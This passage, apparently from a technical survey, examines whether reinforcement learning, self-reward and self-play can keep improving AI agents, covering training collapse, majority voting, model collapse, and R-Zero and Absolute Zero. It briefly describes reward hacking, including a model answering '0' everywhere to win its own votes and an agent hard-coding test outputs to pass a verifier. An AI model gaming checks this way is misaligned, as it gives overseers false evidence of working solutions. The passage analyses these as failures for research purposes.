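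Cheng and colleagues think that training mainly changes which strategies a model prefers. A strategy that works on the training problems also becomes more likely on similar-looking tasks, even if those tasks need a different one. On 240 questions, the average number of distinct strategies in a model's answers fell from 3.24 to 2.66 after training, although about 13% of the trained model's answers used strategies that had not appeared in 16 attempts by the original. An agent that trains for a long time on mathematics and code could surpass human experts in those fields while getting worse at other work it would need to do well to be generally superhuman.

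### Rise and collapse

In *Self-Improvement Can Self-Regress*, Lin (2026) describes a model whose performance collapsed on the tasks it was practising. The 7-billion-parameter model was trained with REINFORCE on competitive programming, with a reward of 1 for a correct program and 0 otherwise. Its success rate rose from 25% to 81% in the first 50 steps, then fell to nearly zero by step 200.

That was a single run, but the same pattern appeared in repeated experiments. Lin trained models in ten consecutive blocks of 20 steps, and within a block the success rate typically rose to a peak and then dropped. At the end of all ten blocks, the 7-billion-parameter model averaged 11.8% with REINFORCE and 20.7% with GRPO. With GRPO, more of each block's gain carried over to the next, but the success rate still fell about 17 percentage points from peak to end within a block with either method. Penalties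 for moving the weights too far didn't prevent this drop.

Stopping each block soon after the step where the previous one peaked, and continuing from the best saved version, raised the REINFORCE result to 22.2%. Combining this with GRPO helped in two of three runs, but in the third the model collapsed in the last block, which lowered the average to 17.0%.

Lin's explanation is that training first strengthens useful behaviour from pretraining, then narrows the policy around fragile patterns that happened to earn rewards. This is plausible, but the experiments don't isolate the cause. The collapse doesn't contradict the improvement guarantees described earlier, because those assume exact advantages and very small steps. Long runs don't always collapse, since ScaleRL stayed stable for 37 times as many steps. But ScaleRL needed a carefully tested recipe to do so, and an ordinary recipe can fail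 quickly, as it did with Lin's models.

Agents that use tools over many turns seem especially prone to these problems. Verma trained a search agent whose entropy collapsed at step 30. Attempts to fix this made the entropy explode instead. Clip-Higher alone wasn't enough to solve the problem, and with Clip-Cov the entropy oscillated by smaller and smaller amounts. *Cyclical Entropy Eruption* (2026) found bursts of entropy in small models that learned to search, shop online or do household tasks in a text game. The bursts tended to come after rewards had levelled off, and in one shopping run the reward then fell abruptly.

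Losing variety does more harm when episodes are long. *Long-MDR* (2026) concerns a research agent that may use its tools more than 75 times in one episode. If the agent always makes the same early choice about what to investigate, it never learns what the alternatives would have led to. In one run, entropy fell sharply while the reward was still well below what the agent could reach. The researchers went back to the version saved at step 20 and resumed training with a lower learning rate and a stronger reward for entropy. Training then continued to a new plateau, so the first plateau was not the agent's limit, although getting past it took outside intervention.

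### How much information is in a score?

Even a perfectly stable run may learn slowly, because a pass/fail score contains so little information. If an attempt succeeds with probability p, its score carries on average:

h(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p) bits

A pass/fail score carries the most information, 1 bit, when the success rate is 50%. At a 1% success rate it carries about 0.08 bits, because an expected failure provides almost no information, so a hundred attempts provide about 8 bits. The same is true at a 99% success rate, so turning a fairly reliable agent into an extremely reliable one is also slow.

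In *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025), Toby Ord, a philosopher at the University of Oxford, compares how much a model can learn per token from reinforcement learning and from pretraining. He estimates that a model can learn about 3 bits from each token of text late in pretraining. An agent that writes 10,000 tokens before it receives a pass or fail gets at most 0.0001 bits per token, which is 30,000 times less. The gap grows with the length of the task, reaching a factor of about three million for tasks that take a million tokens.

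These are upper limits on what a model could learn, and Ord doesn't claim that they show how much it does learn. Partial credit can carry more than one bit, and a bit about whether a plan worked may be far more useful than a bit about the wording of a forum comment. Choosing among things a model already knows also takes very little information. Picking the best of 1,000 familiar strategies requires only about 10 bits. Cheng and colleagues' models made about 1.6 million attempts in training. If each attempt was scored pass or fail, the scores carried at most 200 kilobytes in total, yet they were enough to change how the models reasoned.

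Learning many new facts from scores alone would be hard. Ord suspects that reinforcement learning will therefore make models highly skilled at the tasks developers choose, but produce much less of the broad, unplanned improvement that came with pretraining. Cheng and colleagues' mixed results outside mathematics are consistent with this, although their models were small and their training was short.

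### Ord's case that reinforcement learning scales poorly

In *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?* (2025), Ord uses published results to make a separate argument. OpenAI's announcement of o1 included two charts of its performance on AIME, a competition mathematics benchmark. In one, using 100 times as much compute to answer the questions raised the score from roughly 20% to 80%. In the other, using 100 times as much compute for reinforcement learning raised it only from about 33% to 66%. Both curves were close to straight lines on a logarithmic scale, so Ord infers that going from 20% to 80% through training would take 10,000 times as much compute.

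Later models seem to follow the same rule. A chart of o1 and o3 shows the score rising from about 26% to 88% as training compute grew 10,000-fold. OpenAI trained o3 with about ten times as much reinforcement learning as o1, and o3 matched o1 with about a third of the tokens.

Early gains were cheap because reinforcement learning started as a tiny part of the training budget. If it costs 1% as much as pretraining, a tenfold increase raises the total cost by only about 9%. Once it costs as much as pretraining, the same increase makes the total 5.5 times larger. A chart from xAI suggested that spending on reinforcement learning for Grok 4 had reached the level of pretraining by July 2025. Ord expected cheap increases in reinforcement learning to produce one or two more jumps beyond GPT-5. After that, he expected further progress to depend mainly on letting models think for longer, which users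 pay for each time they use the model, whereas a developer pays for training once.

### The replies

In *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026), Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, accepts much of this, including that longer thinking is often a cheaper way to solve a task than more training. But it thinks the figure of 10,000 is weakly supported, because it comes from a few points on charts that OpenAI published without absolute amounts of compute. Better algorithms can also make the curve steeper. ScaleRL improved more than twice as much as GRPO for each tenfold increase in compute, though at a much smaller scale than o1. And OpenAI had little reason to make this part of training efficient while it was a small share of the cost.

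The high cost of thinking may also be temporary. Developers can distil the results of an expensive model's long search into a smaller model. Together with better software and chips, this makes a given level of performance cheaper every year. In April 2025, o4-mini needed about 43 million tokens to score 27% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard problems. By December, GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million, at roughly a third of the cost. Epoch AI estimates that the cost of a given level of performance generally falls by a factor of five to ten per year, but cautions that benchmarks may overstate the abilities of distilled models, which tend to be more brittle.

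Distillation into a cheaper model only lowers the price of something a model could already do. To go beyond that, the model that learns from the search has to become better at searching, as AlphaGo Zero did. Compute used for thinking would then also improve the next round of training, and Ord's sharp division between thinking and training would no longer hold. Whether language models can keep this up for many rounds is an open question that can't be settled from Ord's charts or Epoch AI's prices.

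### What is known about the largest models

Developers publish little about how much reinforcement learning they do. In a 2025 analysis, Epoch AI estimated that DeepSeek-R1's reinforcement learning used about 20% as much compute as its pretraining. Khatri and colleagues give 3.75% for DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a related model. OpenAI's o3 came four months after o1 and used ten times as much reinforcement learning compute. At that pace, reinforcement learning compute would grow from 1% of pretraining compute to 100% in eight months. After that, Epoch AI expected it to grow only as fast as training compute in general, about fourfold a year.

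This slowdown would matter a great deal if Ord's estimate were right, because a 10,000-fold increase takes 16 months at the earlier pace but more than six and a half years at the slower one. *METR Time Horizons* (2026), a forum post about how long a task AI agents can complete, also predicts a slowdown. It attributes the fast progress of 2024 and 2025 partly to the growth of reinforcement learning, and expects progress to slow in 2026 or 2027, when the overall budget limits that growth. Frontier models have kept improving since Ord wrote, but developers have also changed their pretraining, algorithms and tasks, so the return on reinforcement learning alone can't be determined from that improvement.

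Meta, which released its Muse Spark model in April, made the clearest disclosure of 2026. Fortune (2026) reported Meta's claim that its reinforcement learning now produced "smooth, predictable gains". Meta's plots showed both pass@1 and pass@16 on the training tasks rising linearly with the logarithm of training steps. This suggests that a large developer can avoid the instabilities that affect smaller experiments. The rise in pass@16 is also a good sign for variety, though the losses Yue and colleagues found appeared mostly at a hundred or more attempts.

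Meta measured compute in steps, and a step can contain any number of attempts, so the plots can't be compared with Ord's estimate. They also don't establish whether there is a ceiling, because the middle of Khatri and colleagues' curve is also nearly straight on a logarithmic scale. In the example with a ceiling of 0.6, the success rate rises from 0.30 at a third of C_mid to 0.40 at C_mid and 0.50 at three times C_mid, and the line begins to bend only after that.

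## Can an agent keep improving on rewards it gives itself?

Most intellectual work has no verifier, so a generally superhuman agent would probably have to learn partly from its own judgement. In *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) add that once a model passes human ability, people may not know the right answers well enough to supply the rewards.

### Judging an answer can be easier than producing one

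Finding two whole numbers above 1 that multiply to 2,491 takes some searching, but checking that 47 × 53 = 2,491 takes seconds. If a model is likewise better at judging answers than at producing them, it can make many attempts, keep the ones it judges best and train on those. Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, measure the benefit of this selection as the generation–verification gap:

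gap = J(after selection) − J(before selection)

J is the average true score. The model selects without seeing the correct answers, which researchers then use to measure the gap.

Suppose a model makes 100 attempts at a question and 40 are correct. It then judges its own attempts, accepting 80% of the correct ones and 40% of the wrong ones. This leaves 32 correct and 24 wrong attempts, so the share that is correct rises from 40% to 57%, a gap of 17 percentage points. If the model accepted correct and wrong attempts at the same rate, the gap would be zero. The relative gap is the gap divided by the largest possible improvement, here 60 points, or about 29%.

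Song and colleagues measured the gap for several families of open models, with 128 attempts per question. On mathematics problems, the smallest models gained little or nothing with most ways of judging, even though they got some answers right. With the more reliable ways of judging, the relative gap grew with the compute used in pretraining, perhaps in proportion to its logarithm. The gap also depended heavily on the task, as these results for Qwen-2 models show:

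| Model size (parameters) | Trivia accuracy | Trivia gap | Sudoku accuracy | Sudoku gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 13.9% | 0.0 points | 0.6% | 0.0 points |
| 7 billion | 29.1% | 0.8 points | 2.1% | −0.1 points |
| 72 billion | 41.5% | 0.3 points | 8.8% | 17.0 points |

Recognising the right answer to a trivia question takes the same knowledge as producing it, so a model hardly benefits from selecting among its own answers. On 4×4 Sudoku puzzles, which are much easier to check than to solve, selection nearly tripled the largest model's accuracy. The smaller models gained nothing, probably because they couldn't check even these solutions reliably.

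Song and colleagues also had models judge other models' answers. The gap grew with the judge's ability and shrank as the answering model got stronger, because a stronger model's mistakes are harder to spot. Repeated training therefore tends to close the gap unless the agent's judgement improves along with its answers.

When Song and colleagues repeated the cycle on grade-school mathematics, the gap fell almost to zero within two or three rounds, at a similar rate for models with 7 billion and 72 billion parameters. When allowed many attempts, the models also solved fewer problems than they had before self-training, much like models trained with verifiers. One likely reason is that they failed to recognise rare correct answers and settled on common wrong ones. In the two smaller models, part of the first round's improvement came from learning the required answer format, which has little to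 do with reasoning.

Better judging can widen the gap, which gives the agent more to learn from. Keeping only the attempts that passed three different kinds of self-check gave the 72-billion-parameter Qwen-2 model a gap of 3.7 points, compared with 2.5 for the best single check. However, the combined check also has limits.

### Sharpening

*Self-Improvement in Language Models* (Huang, Block and colleagues, 2024) explains such gains as sharpening, meaning that training makes it easier for the model to use knowledge it already contains. The paper's main example is the probability a model assigns to a complete answer. Because the model writes one token at a time, it can miss the answer with the highest probability.

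Suppose a model starts its answer with A 60% of the time and with B 40% of the time. After A, it has three equally likely ways to continue, so each of those answers has a probability of 20%. After B, it continues in one way 90% of the time, which gives that answer a probability of 36%. Software that always picks the most likely next token will start with A and never reach the most likely answer.

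Finding a model's most probable answer can take an impractical amount of search when answers are long, but computing the probability of a given answer is easy. Huang and colleagues therefore sampled 50 answers per question and kept the most probable one. Across seven models and six tasks, this often worked better than picking the most likely token at each step. Training some of the models on the selected answers also improved performance. This stored the result of the selection in the weights, so those models no longer needed to sample 50 answers to benefit from it.

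Sharpening trains a model by rewarding its own most likely answers. The model has no game results to correct it, as AlphaGo Zero did, so sharpening helps only to the extent that those answers are right. Sharpening also depends on variety in the model's answers, and it reduces that variety. If the model gives the same answer 50 times, there is no better one to choose.

### Majority voting

A simple form of self-reward is a vote. The model answers a question several times, and each attempt earns 1 if it matches the most common answer and 0 otherwise.

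Suppose there are two possible answers and the model makes five independent attempts, each correct with probability p. The majority is right if at least three attempts are, which has this probability:

v(p) = 10p³(1 − p)² + 5p⁴(1 − p) + p⁵

If p is 0.6, the vote is right with probability 0.68. If p is 0.4, the vote is right with probability only 0.32. Now suppose each round of training makes a single attempt as accurate as the previous round's vote:

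| Chance of being right at the start | After 1 round | After 2 | After 3 | After 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0.68 | 0.81 | 0.95 | 0.999 |
| 0.40 | 0.32 | 0.19 | 0.05 | 0.001 |

In both cases the model ends up putting all its probability on one answer, but in the second case that answer is wrong. A probability of exactly 0.5 does not change, but any small deviation from it grows.

This process can still raise average accuracy. If the model starts at 0.6 on 70% of the questions and at 0.4 on the rest, its accuracy rises from 54% to 70%. It then stops, because unanimous votes give no training signal. In this model, the ceiling is the share of questions on which the most common answer was right at the start. (With more than two possible answers, the right one need not have a majority. A model that is right 30% of the time can still win the vote if its mistakes are scattered.)

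### Why wrong votes can still help

The calculation treats each question separately, but the model uses the same weights to answer all of them. Wilson, Huang and Huang (2026), in *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients*, argue that this makes voting more useful than the calculation implies. They cite an experiment in which training on votes raised the majority-vote accuracy of a 7-billion-parameter model from 66.4% to 85.2% on MATH-500. If training on one question didn't affect the model's answers to others, it could hardly have changed which answers won the vote.

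In the researchers' own measurements, a question's contribution to an update caused less than 1% of the change in the model's output on that question, and the other questions in the batch caused the rest. A single wrong vote therefore does little harm, and the overall effect depends on how the errors add up. The useful parts of the updates point in a shared direction, so their sum grows in proportion to the number of questions, while unrelated errors partly cancel, so their sum grows only with the square root of that number. Going from 16 questions to 256 makes the useful part 16 times larger and the error only 4 times larger.

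Wilson and colleagues tested this by deliberately giving some attempts the wrong reward. If they flip each reward with probability ε, the average difference in reward between right and wrong attempts falls from 1 to 1 − 2ε. Flipping 20% at random should therefore make the average update 40% smaller without changing its direction. They compared this with flipping the same share according to a rule that favoured short answers over long ones. The table gives the estimated cosine between the resulting update and the correct one, where 1 means the same direction, 0 means unrelated and −1 means opposite:

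| Share of rewards flipped | At random | By answer length |
|---|---|---|
| About 10% | 1.00 | 0.77 |
| About 20% | 1.01 | 0.29 |
| About 30% | 1.04 | −0.13 |

(Sampling error can push an estimate slightly above 1.) For the same model, majority voting gave the wrong reward to 7.5% of attempts and had a cosine of 0.997, so its mistakes behaved almost like random ones.

Training on majority votes also helped on questions where the vote was wrong. Before training, a 4-billion-parameter model's most common answer was wrong on 66 hard test problems. After 20 steps of training on votes for other problems, it was right on 13 of them, about three times as many as expected by chance. Training on true answers worked better, raising majority-vote accuracy on MATH-500 from 74.7% to 84.5%, compared with 77.2% for training on votes. These were short runs on a single model, and Wilson and colleagues found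 signs that the errors of successive steps were not quite independent. They expect voting to fail where a model makes the same underlying error on many questions.

Whether such training works also depends on what the model learned earlier. In *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?*, Rahman, Shen and colleagues (2026) trained models on very little data, on partly wrong labels and on self-generated rewards. Models with strong pretraining in a subject could improve under all three conditions, while others tended to memorise. For example, when Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B was trained on only eight correctly labelled mathematics problems, its reward kept rising for about 300 steps and its MATH-500 score rose by 30 points. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct came close to its maximum reward after 55 steps, when its score had risen by only 11 points.

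The Llama models often reached correct answers through reasoning that didn't support them. With more pretraining on mathematics and fine-tuning on written-out reasoning, a Llama base model improved under all three conditions. This fits the sharpening account, since self-reward worked best in models that had already learned sound reasoning from earlier training.

### From early gains to collapse

Shafayat and colleagues tested how long voting can keep improving a model. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on three sets of mathematics problems, with 32 attempts per problem, without giving it the correct answers. At its best, the model was about twice as accurate on separate competition problems as before training. With two of the three training sets, it matched a model trained on the correct answers.

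On the third set, which contained about 17,000 harder problems, accuracy peaked after 400 to 600 steps at about three quarters of what training on true answers eventually achieved. It then fell sharply, just as the self-reward jumped. The collapsed model wrote nearly random text followed by the same final answer to almost every question. The same collapse happened on one of the easier sets when training continued for longer.

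*Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (Zhang, Yao and colleagues, 2025) gives a simple hypothetical example of this kind of reward hacking, in which a model answers "0" to every mathematics problem. Every vote is unanimous, so every attempt earns the full reward. On AIME, where answers range from 0 to 999, the model would get about one problem in a thousand right if the answers were evenly spread. Further training on this reward would leave the model unchanged, unless a penalty for drift pulled it back.

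Cancellation doesn't prevent this collapse, probably because the reward for agreement pushes the same way on every question. The push may be too weak to matter in a short run but could still dominate a long one. Training on a small set can avoid the problem. When Shafayat and colleagues trained a model on the 30 problems of one AIME competition, it settled on one answer per problem and stopped changing while its accuracy was still high.

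They also tried three remedies on the larger set:

- They used a small set of problems with known answers to stop training near its peak. Holding back 1% of the data was enough.
- They took the votes from the original model instead of the current one. Training became stable and reached a similar peak, but these labels can't improve as the agent does.
- They trained only on the easiest third of the problems. This prevented reward hacking through three passes over the data.

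In *Co-rewarding*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2025) instead reword each question and reward answers to one version for matching the majority vote on the other. With this method, Qwen3-8B-Base scored 93.7% on grade-school math problems, compared with 89.8% for ordinary voting and 87.3% for training on correct answers. On the harder MATH-500, it scored 81.2%, compared with 79.8% for ordinary voting and 82.6% for training on correct answers. In another version of the method, a slowly updated copy of the model casts the votes. Both versions make training less likely to collapse, but a model that answered "0" to every question would still earn full reward in the version that uses reworded questions.

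### What the guarantees cover

Fu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Why Self-Rewarding Works*, prove that repeated self-rewarding can converge even from a poor starting model. In their theory, the reward for an answer is the logarithm of the probability that the current model gives it. They measure the model's uncertainty with a condition number:

κ = average over questions of 1 / (probability of the model's likeliest answer)

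If an answer has 20 tokens and the model gives each one a probability of 0.8, the whole answer has a probability of about 1.2%, so κ is about 87. On some problems, any single-round training method must fail at a rate of at least roughly √(κ log|Π| / n), where n is the number of samples and |Π| is the number of models considered. Repeating the process makes this dependence on the starting model shrink exponentially. The remaining error shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, so halving it takes four times as many samples.

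Fu and colleagues define the best answer as the one the model itself finds most likely, so their guarantees cover whether the model agrees with itself, not whether it is right. In an idealised version of their update, each round can square the odds between two answers. If the model initially gives one answer a probability of 0.6, that probability rises to 0.69, 0.84 and 0.96 over three rounds, whether the answer is right or wrong. The theory explains why self-rewarding can converge, but researchers have to measure accuracy separately.

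### Overoptimised rewards and imperfect verifiers

Researchers studied the same problem earlier with reward models, which are separate networks trained to predict human ratings. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, let a large reward model stand in for human judgement and trained smaller ones to imitate it. They then optimised language models against the imitations and tracked the score from the original. It rose at first and then fell, while the imitation's score kept rising. Two formulas fitted the results:

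selecting the best of many answers: true score = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: true score = d(α − β ln d)

The variable d is the square root of the KL divergence, a measure of how far the new policy has moved from the original one, and the constants α and β differ between the two methods. In the first formula, if α = 1 and β = 0.1, the true score peaks at 2.5 when d = 5 and falls back to zero when d = 10. The true score peaked higher with larger reward models trained on more data.

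Shafayat and colleagues saw this pattern develop more suddenly, with KL divergence and self-reward both rising sharply as accuracy collapsed. Gao and colleagues' curves don't directly apply to that case because their judge stayed fixed, while a model that votes on its own answers changes its judge at every step. Wilson and colleagues also measured a typical reward model's error before any training against it. Its average update pointed only about 11 degrees away from the correct one, but this error was shared across questions, so larger batches would not remove it.

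Selection without training can have the same problem. In one of Song and colleagues' methods, a model compares its answers in pairs, and the winners go on to the next round. Each round generally improved accuracy less than the last, because more and more of the surviving answers had won through the model's mistakes in judging.

An agent can also hack the reward from a verifier. If a programming task comes with three tests, the agent can write a program that recognises the three inputs and prints the expected outputs. Suppose an agent finds a genuine solution once in 1,000 attempts and a trick like this once in 100. About 10 of every 11 passing attempts will then be tricks, so training mostly reinforces the trick. But a verifier has the advantage of staying the same as the agent trains, so people can find and repair the flaw. A proof checker leaves far fewer openings, although an agent could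 still exploit a problem that was badly translated into formal language.

### Can a closed loop create information?

A common argument against self-improvement is that a system can't get more information out of itself than people put in. The data-processing inequality makes this precise:

I(world; output) ≤ I(world; weights)

I is mutual information, the number of bits that one thing reveals about another. The inequality holds whenever the output depends only on the weights and on random numbers unrelated to the world. If a laboratory measured the melting point of a new compound yesterday, a model trained before then can't recover the result by sampling its own answers. It might predict the result from known chemistry, but it needs outside information for anything that doesn't follow from what it already knows.

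Many valuable discoveries aren't new information in this sense. The factors of 2,491 follow from the rules of arithmetic, so they provide zero bits to anyone who knows the rules, but finding them still takes work. The best moves in Go likewise follow from its rules, and AlphaGo Zero became superhuman without training on human games. Huang and colleagues therefore describe self-improvement as a computational process that turns knowledge a model already has into a form it can use.

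So the inequality doesn't stop an agent in a closed loop from passing human ability in mathematics, games or much of programming. It may also allow considerable progress in empirical fields, since a model trained on millions of papers could draw conclusions that no single person has. But it rules out learning the results of experiments that nobody has run, unless those results follow from existing knowledge. An agent that runs the experiments is no longer in a closed loop.

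A more practical obstacle is that errors accumulate. If each step of an argument is right 99% of the time and nothing checks the steps, an argument with 100 steps is entirely right only 37% of the time. A model that trains on a wrong conclusion may then use it as a premise in later arguments. A proof checker adds few facts about the world, but it prevents this because it applies known rules far more reliably than the model does. The limit on unaided self-reward in mathematics therefore seems to be how well a model can catch its own mistakes.

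### Training on unfiltered output

Without any selection, even this kind of progress stops. Suppose a model samples answers at temperature 1, which means with exactly the probabilities it assigns to them, and then trains to make all of those answers more likely. The average update is:

Σ π(y) ∇ log π(y) = Σ ∇π(y) = ∇ Σ π(y) = ∇ 1 = 0

Training pushes up the probability of each answer y in proportion to how often y appears. These pushes cancel exactly on average because the probabilities must add up to 1.

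The result changes at other temperatures. Sampling at a temperature T raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales, so a temperature of 0.5 squares the odds between two answers. If the model learns to match these samples, its preferences sharpen in every round, as they do in the idealised version of Fu and colleagues' update. At temperatures above 1, its preferences flatten instead.

Even at temperature 1, training on a finite sample changes the model randomly. A phrase with a probability of one in 1,000 will be missing from 1,000 samples 37% of the time. A model that exactly matches such a sample will never produce the phrase, so the phrase can't return in later rounds. This loss of rare material is the beginning of model collapse, which Shumailov and colleagues (2024) described in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*. Unlike the collapse under majority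 voting, it can happen without any reward.

Gerstgrasser and colleagues (2024) replied in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* that models collapse when generated data replaces the original data, but not when it is added to the original data. For example, suppose a program estimates people's average height from 1,000 measurements, generates 1,000 artificial measurements around that estimate, and repeats. If it uses only the newest measurements each time, the variance of its error grows in proportion to the number of rounds, so after 100 rounds the typical error is 10 times as large. If it keeps all the measurements, the variance is multiplied by 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 and so on, which never exceeds 1.65, so the typical error grows by at most about 28%. Keeping the original data therefore limits the error, but the artificial measurements never improve the estimate.

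Researchers still debate how serious model collapse will be in practice. In *Language Generation with Replay*, Racca, Valko and Sanyal (2026) analyse a game in which a program sees valid sentences from an unknown language and must eventually produce only new valid ones. An opponent may mix the program's earlier outputs, including its mistakes, into the examples. If the language comes from a finite list of possibilities, the program can still succeed. For some much larger collections of possible languages, it can succeed only if its outputs are not recycled. These results concern what is possible in principle, so they don't predict how quickly a real model would deteriorate.

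It is also unclear how much of this carries over to reinforcement learning, which selects among outputs instead of imitating them all. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *When Updating Stops Being Learning*, looked for a related loss of novelty in a system that writes its own questions and votes on its own answers. After each round, they trained a small model on the text the system had produced and measured how much worse it predicted the next round's text. The difference reached zero in round 3. Accuracy on separate problems peaked in round 4 and started to decline in round 9. The measure doesn't test whether new text is correct, so nonsense could score highly, but in this run it gave an early warning that more questions were no longer supplying anything new to learn.

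## Can an agent keep improving on tasks it sets itself?

An agent eventually stops learning from a fixed set of tasks, because it ends up always solving some and never solving the rest. In *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance*, Bailey, Wen and colleagues (2026) trained a model on 3,323 problems in the proof language Lean. After about four million attempts with ordinary reinforcement learning, or roughly 1,200 per problem, the model had still not solved 1,346 of the problems.

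To keep improving, the agent needs new tasks that lie between what it can do and what it can't. Self-play supplies these automatically in board games. In mathematics and programming, researchers imitate this with two roles. A task generator invents tasks, and a solver attempts them. (Different papers call the generator a proposer, a challenger or a conjecturer.)

### Tasks at the edge of the solver's ability

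If the solver passes a task with probability p, the strength of the learning signal is roughly proportional to p(1 − p), which is the variance of a pass/fail reward and also the gradient in the earlier example with one weight. This equals 0.25 at p = 0.5, 0.09 at p = 0.1 and about 0.01 at p = 0.01, so a task that the solver passes half the time gives about 25 times as much signal per attempt as one that it passes 1% or 99% of the time. Because a task gives little signal once the solver has mastered it, the generator has to keep finding harder ones.

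Most methods use this idea to train the generator. The solver tries each new task several times, and the generator earns a reward that depends on the success rate. In one common version, the reward is zero if all attempts fail or all succeed, and otherwise it is 1 minus the success rate. With eight attempts per task, the generator's expected reward is:

(1 − p) − (1 − p)⁸

This is highest at p ≈ 0.26, so the generator does best with tasks that the solver passes about a quarter of the time.

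The formula rewards difficulty, whether or not the task is worth learning. A generator could produce multiplication problems with longer and longer numbers and keep the success rate near 26% forever, in which case the solver would get better at multiplication but perhaps at nothing else.

### Absolute Zero

Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Absolute Zero*, used a programming language to check the tasks as well as the answers. One language model plays both roles. Every task consists of a Python program, an input and the output that the program returns for it. A training step goes as follows:

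1. The model reads some of its earlier tasks and writes a different program with an input for it.
2. Python runs the program. The task is valid if the program returns something without an error, avoids a list of risky packages and gives the same output on a second run.
3. The solver sees part of the task and works out the rest. It may have to predict the output, find an input that gives a stated output, or write a program that fits several examples.
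4. Python checks the answer. It accepts any input that produces the right output, and it tests a new program on examples that the solver has not seen.
5. A policy-gradient update changes the model's weights, using the rewards from both roles.

Python computes the answer to each task the model generates, so the model can set itself problems it usually gets wrong and still train on correct answers.

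The only task that Zhao and colleagues supplied was a program that returns its input unchanged. (The "zero" refers to training tasks. The model had already learned from a great deal of human text and code.) They measured the average of coding and mathematics scores on standard benchmarks:

| Qwen2.5-Coder model | Before | After | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 billion parameters | 35.0 | 40.7 | 5.7 |
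| 7 billion | 40.2 | 50.4 | 10.2 |
| 14 billion | 40.1 | 53.3 | 13.2 |

The 7-billion-parameter model scored 1.8 points higher than the best comparable model trained on tasks written by people. On tests similar to the training tasks, the smallest model seemed to level off, while the two larger ones were still improving after 200 steps.

Much of the gain was in mathematics, where the 7-billion-parameter model's score rose from 23.9 to 39.1 even though all its training tasks were about code. Some of this gain may reflect ability the model already had rather than transfer from code, since Qwen's own instruction-tuned model of the same size scored 37.0 in mathematics without any of this training.

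*Learning to Optimize through Solver-Grounded Self-Play* (2026) applies a similar method to optimisation problems and reports an average accuracy of 81.6% on six benchmarks without any expert-labelled training data. With a pass/fail reward for the solver, the average was 68.0%, so how the check is converted into a reward also matters.

### R-Zero

Huang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *R-Zero*, replaced the outside check with a vote. They started with two copies of one model and trained them in turn. In each round, the task generator trains for 5 steps while the solver stays fixed. The solver answers each new mathematics question ten times, and p̂ is the share of answers that match the most common one. The generator's reward is:

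1 − 2|p̂ − ½|

The reward for a question is 1 if five of the ten answers agree, 0.4 if eight agree and 0 if all ten do. Questions worded much like others in the same batch earn less.

The generator then writes 8,000 questions. Huang and colleagues keep those on which three to seven of the ten answers agree. The solver trains on these questions for 15 steps, earning a reward for matching the majority answer.

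Here p̂ measures agreement, not accuracy. If a question is ambiguous and the solver reads it one way half the time, p̂ is about 0.5 and the generator gets the full reward. Discarding questions with very little agreement removes some ambiguous questions. Without this filter, the average score on general reasoning fell from 31.2 to 26.7.

These are the results for a model with 4 billion parameters. The score is an average over seven mathematics benchmarks, and another model, Gemini, judged whether the majority answers were right:

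| Round | Mathematics score | Majority answers that were right |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 42.6 | – |
| 1 | 48.1 | 71% |
| 2 | 48.4 | 56% |
| 3 | 49.1 | 49% |
| 4 | 46.5 | 42% |
| 5 | 42.9 | – |

Most of the improvement in *R-Zero* came in the first round. According to its project page, an 8-billion-parameter model started at 49.2 and scored 53.4, 53.8 and 54.7 over the first three rounds. In a later replication in *R-Diverse* (Li, He and colleagues, 2026), the model had fallen to 53.1 by round 5, slightly below the first-round score on the project page.

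Worsening labels are an obvious possible cause. The questions got harder, as intended. The solver from round 1 answered 59% of that round's questions correctly but only 47% of the questions from round 3. Harder questions make the majority answer less reliable, so the solver trains on more wrong answers. When GPT-4o judged a different sample, accuracy was higher, at 79% in round 1 and 63% in round 3, but it also fell.

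But wrong labels can't be the whole explanation. A model with 0.6 billion parameters peaked after round 1, when 71% of its majority answers were right. The 4-billion-parameter model was still improving in round 3, when only 49% of its majority answers were right. Huang and colleagues suggest that the models may also have lost variety by training only on their own output.

Results were worse when the two roles shared one set of weights. The score peaked after the first round, and by the third only 33% of the majority answers were right. Huang and colleagues think a model that solves its own questions is overconfident because both roles have the same biases. Absolute Zero also uses one model for both roles, but it uses Python to catch the errors they share.

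### Questions that only look different

Li and colleagues found that R-Zero's task generator was repeating itself. For example, a question about chickens and rabbits can require the same calculation as one about cars and wheels while sharing almost no words with it. R-Zero's repetition penalty compares only the wording of questions in the current batch, so the generator can avoid the penalty by changing the story or by returning to a question from an earlier round. GPT-4o classified 71% of new questions as equivalent to earlier ones at the start of the comparison, and 84% by the end.

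R-Diverse has another model translate each question into a short program that would solve it, with generic variables in place of details such as chickens or cars. It then measures how similar the programs are. The generator loses reward for a question whose program resembles any earlier program, or resembles the earlier programs on average. The solver also trains on some old questions so that it stays able to answer them.

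With this method, the 4-billion-parameter model's score rose from 50.7 in round 3 to 52.6 in round 5, where R-Zero had collapsed. The final score was 49.6 without the memory of earlier questions and 50.5 without the comparison of programs. Both methods take their answers from votes, so these results suggest that repetition is an important cause of R-Zero's decline.

R-Diverse's gains slowed, though, from an average of about 2.7 points per round in the first three rounds to about 1 point in the next two. Even with the new penalty, GPT-4o classified 53% of the last round's questions as repeats. Five rounds are also too few to rule out a later collapse, since R-Zero itself showed no sign of one in its first three. The same caution applies to *MM-Zero* (2026), which extends self-play to models that work with images and reports that average accuracy was still rising in the fifth round.

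### Self-Guided Self-Play

Bailey and colleagues ran self-play for much longer, about 200 rounds, and measured progress on a fixed set of 3,323 hard Lean problems, ranging from school to undergraduate level. Lean checks every proof, so wrong labels could not have caused the plateau they saw. Bailey and colleagues traced it to the task generator.

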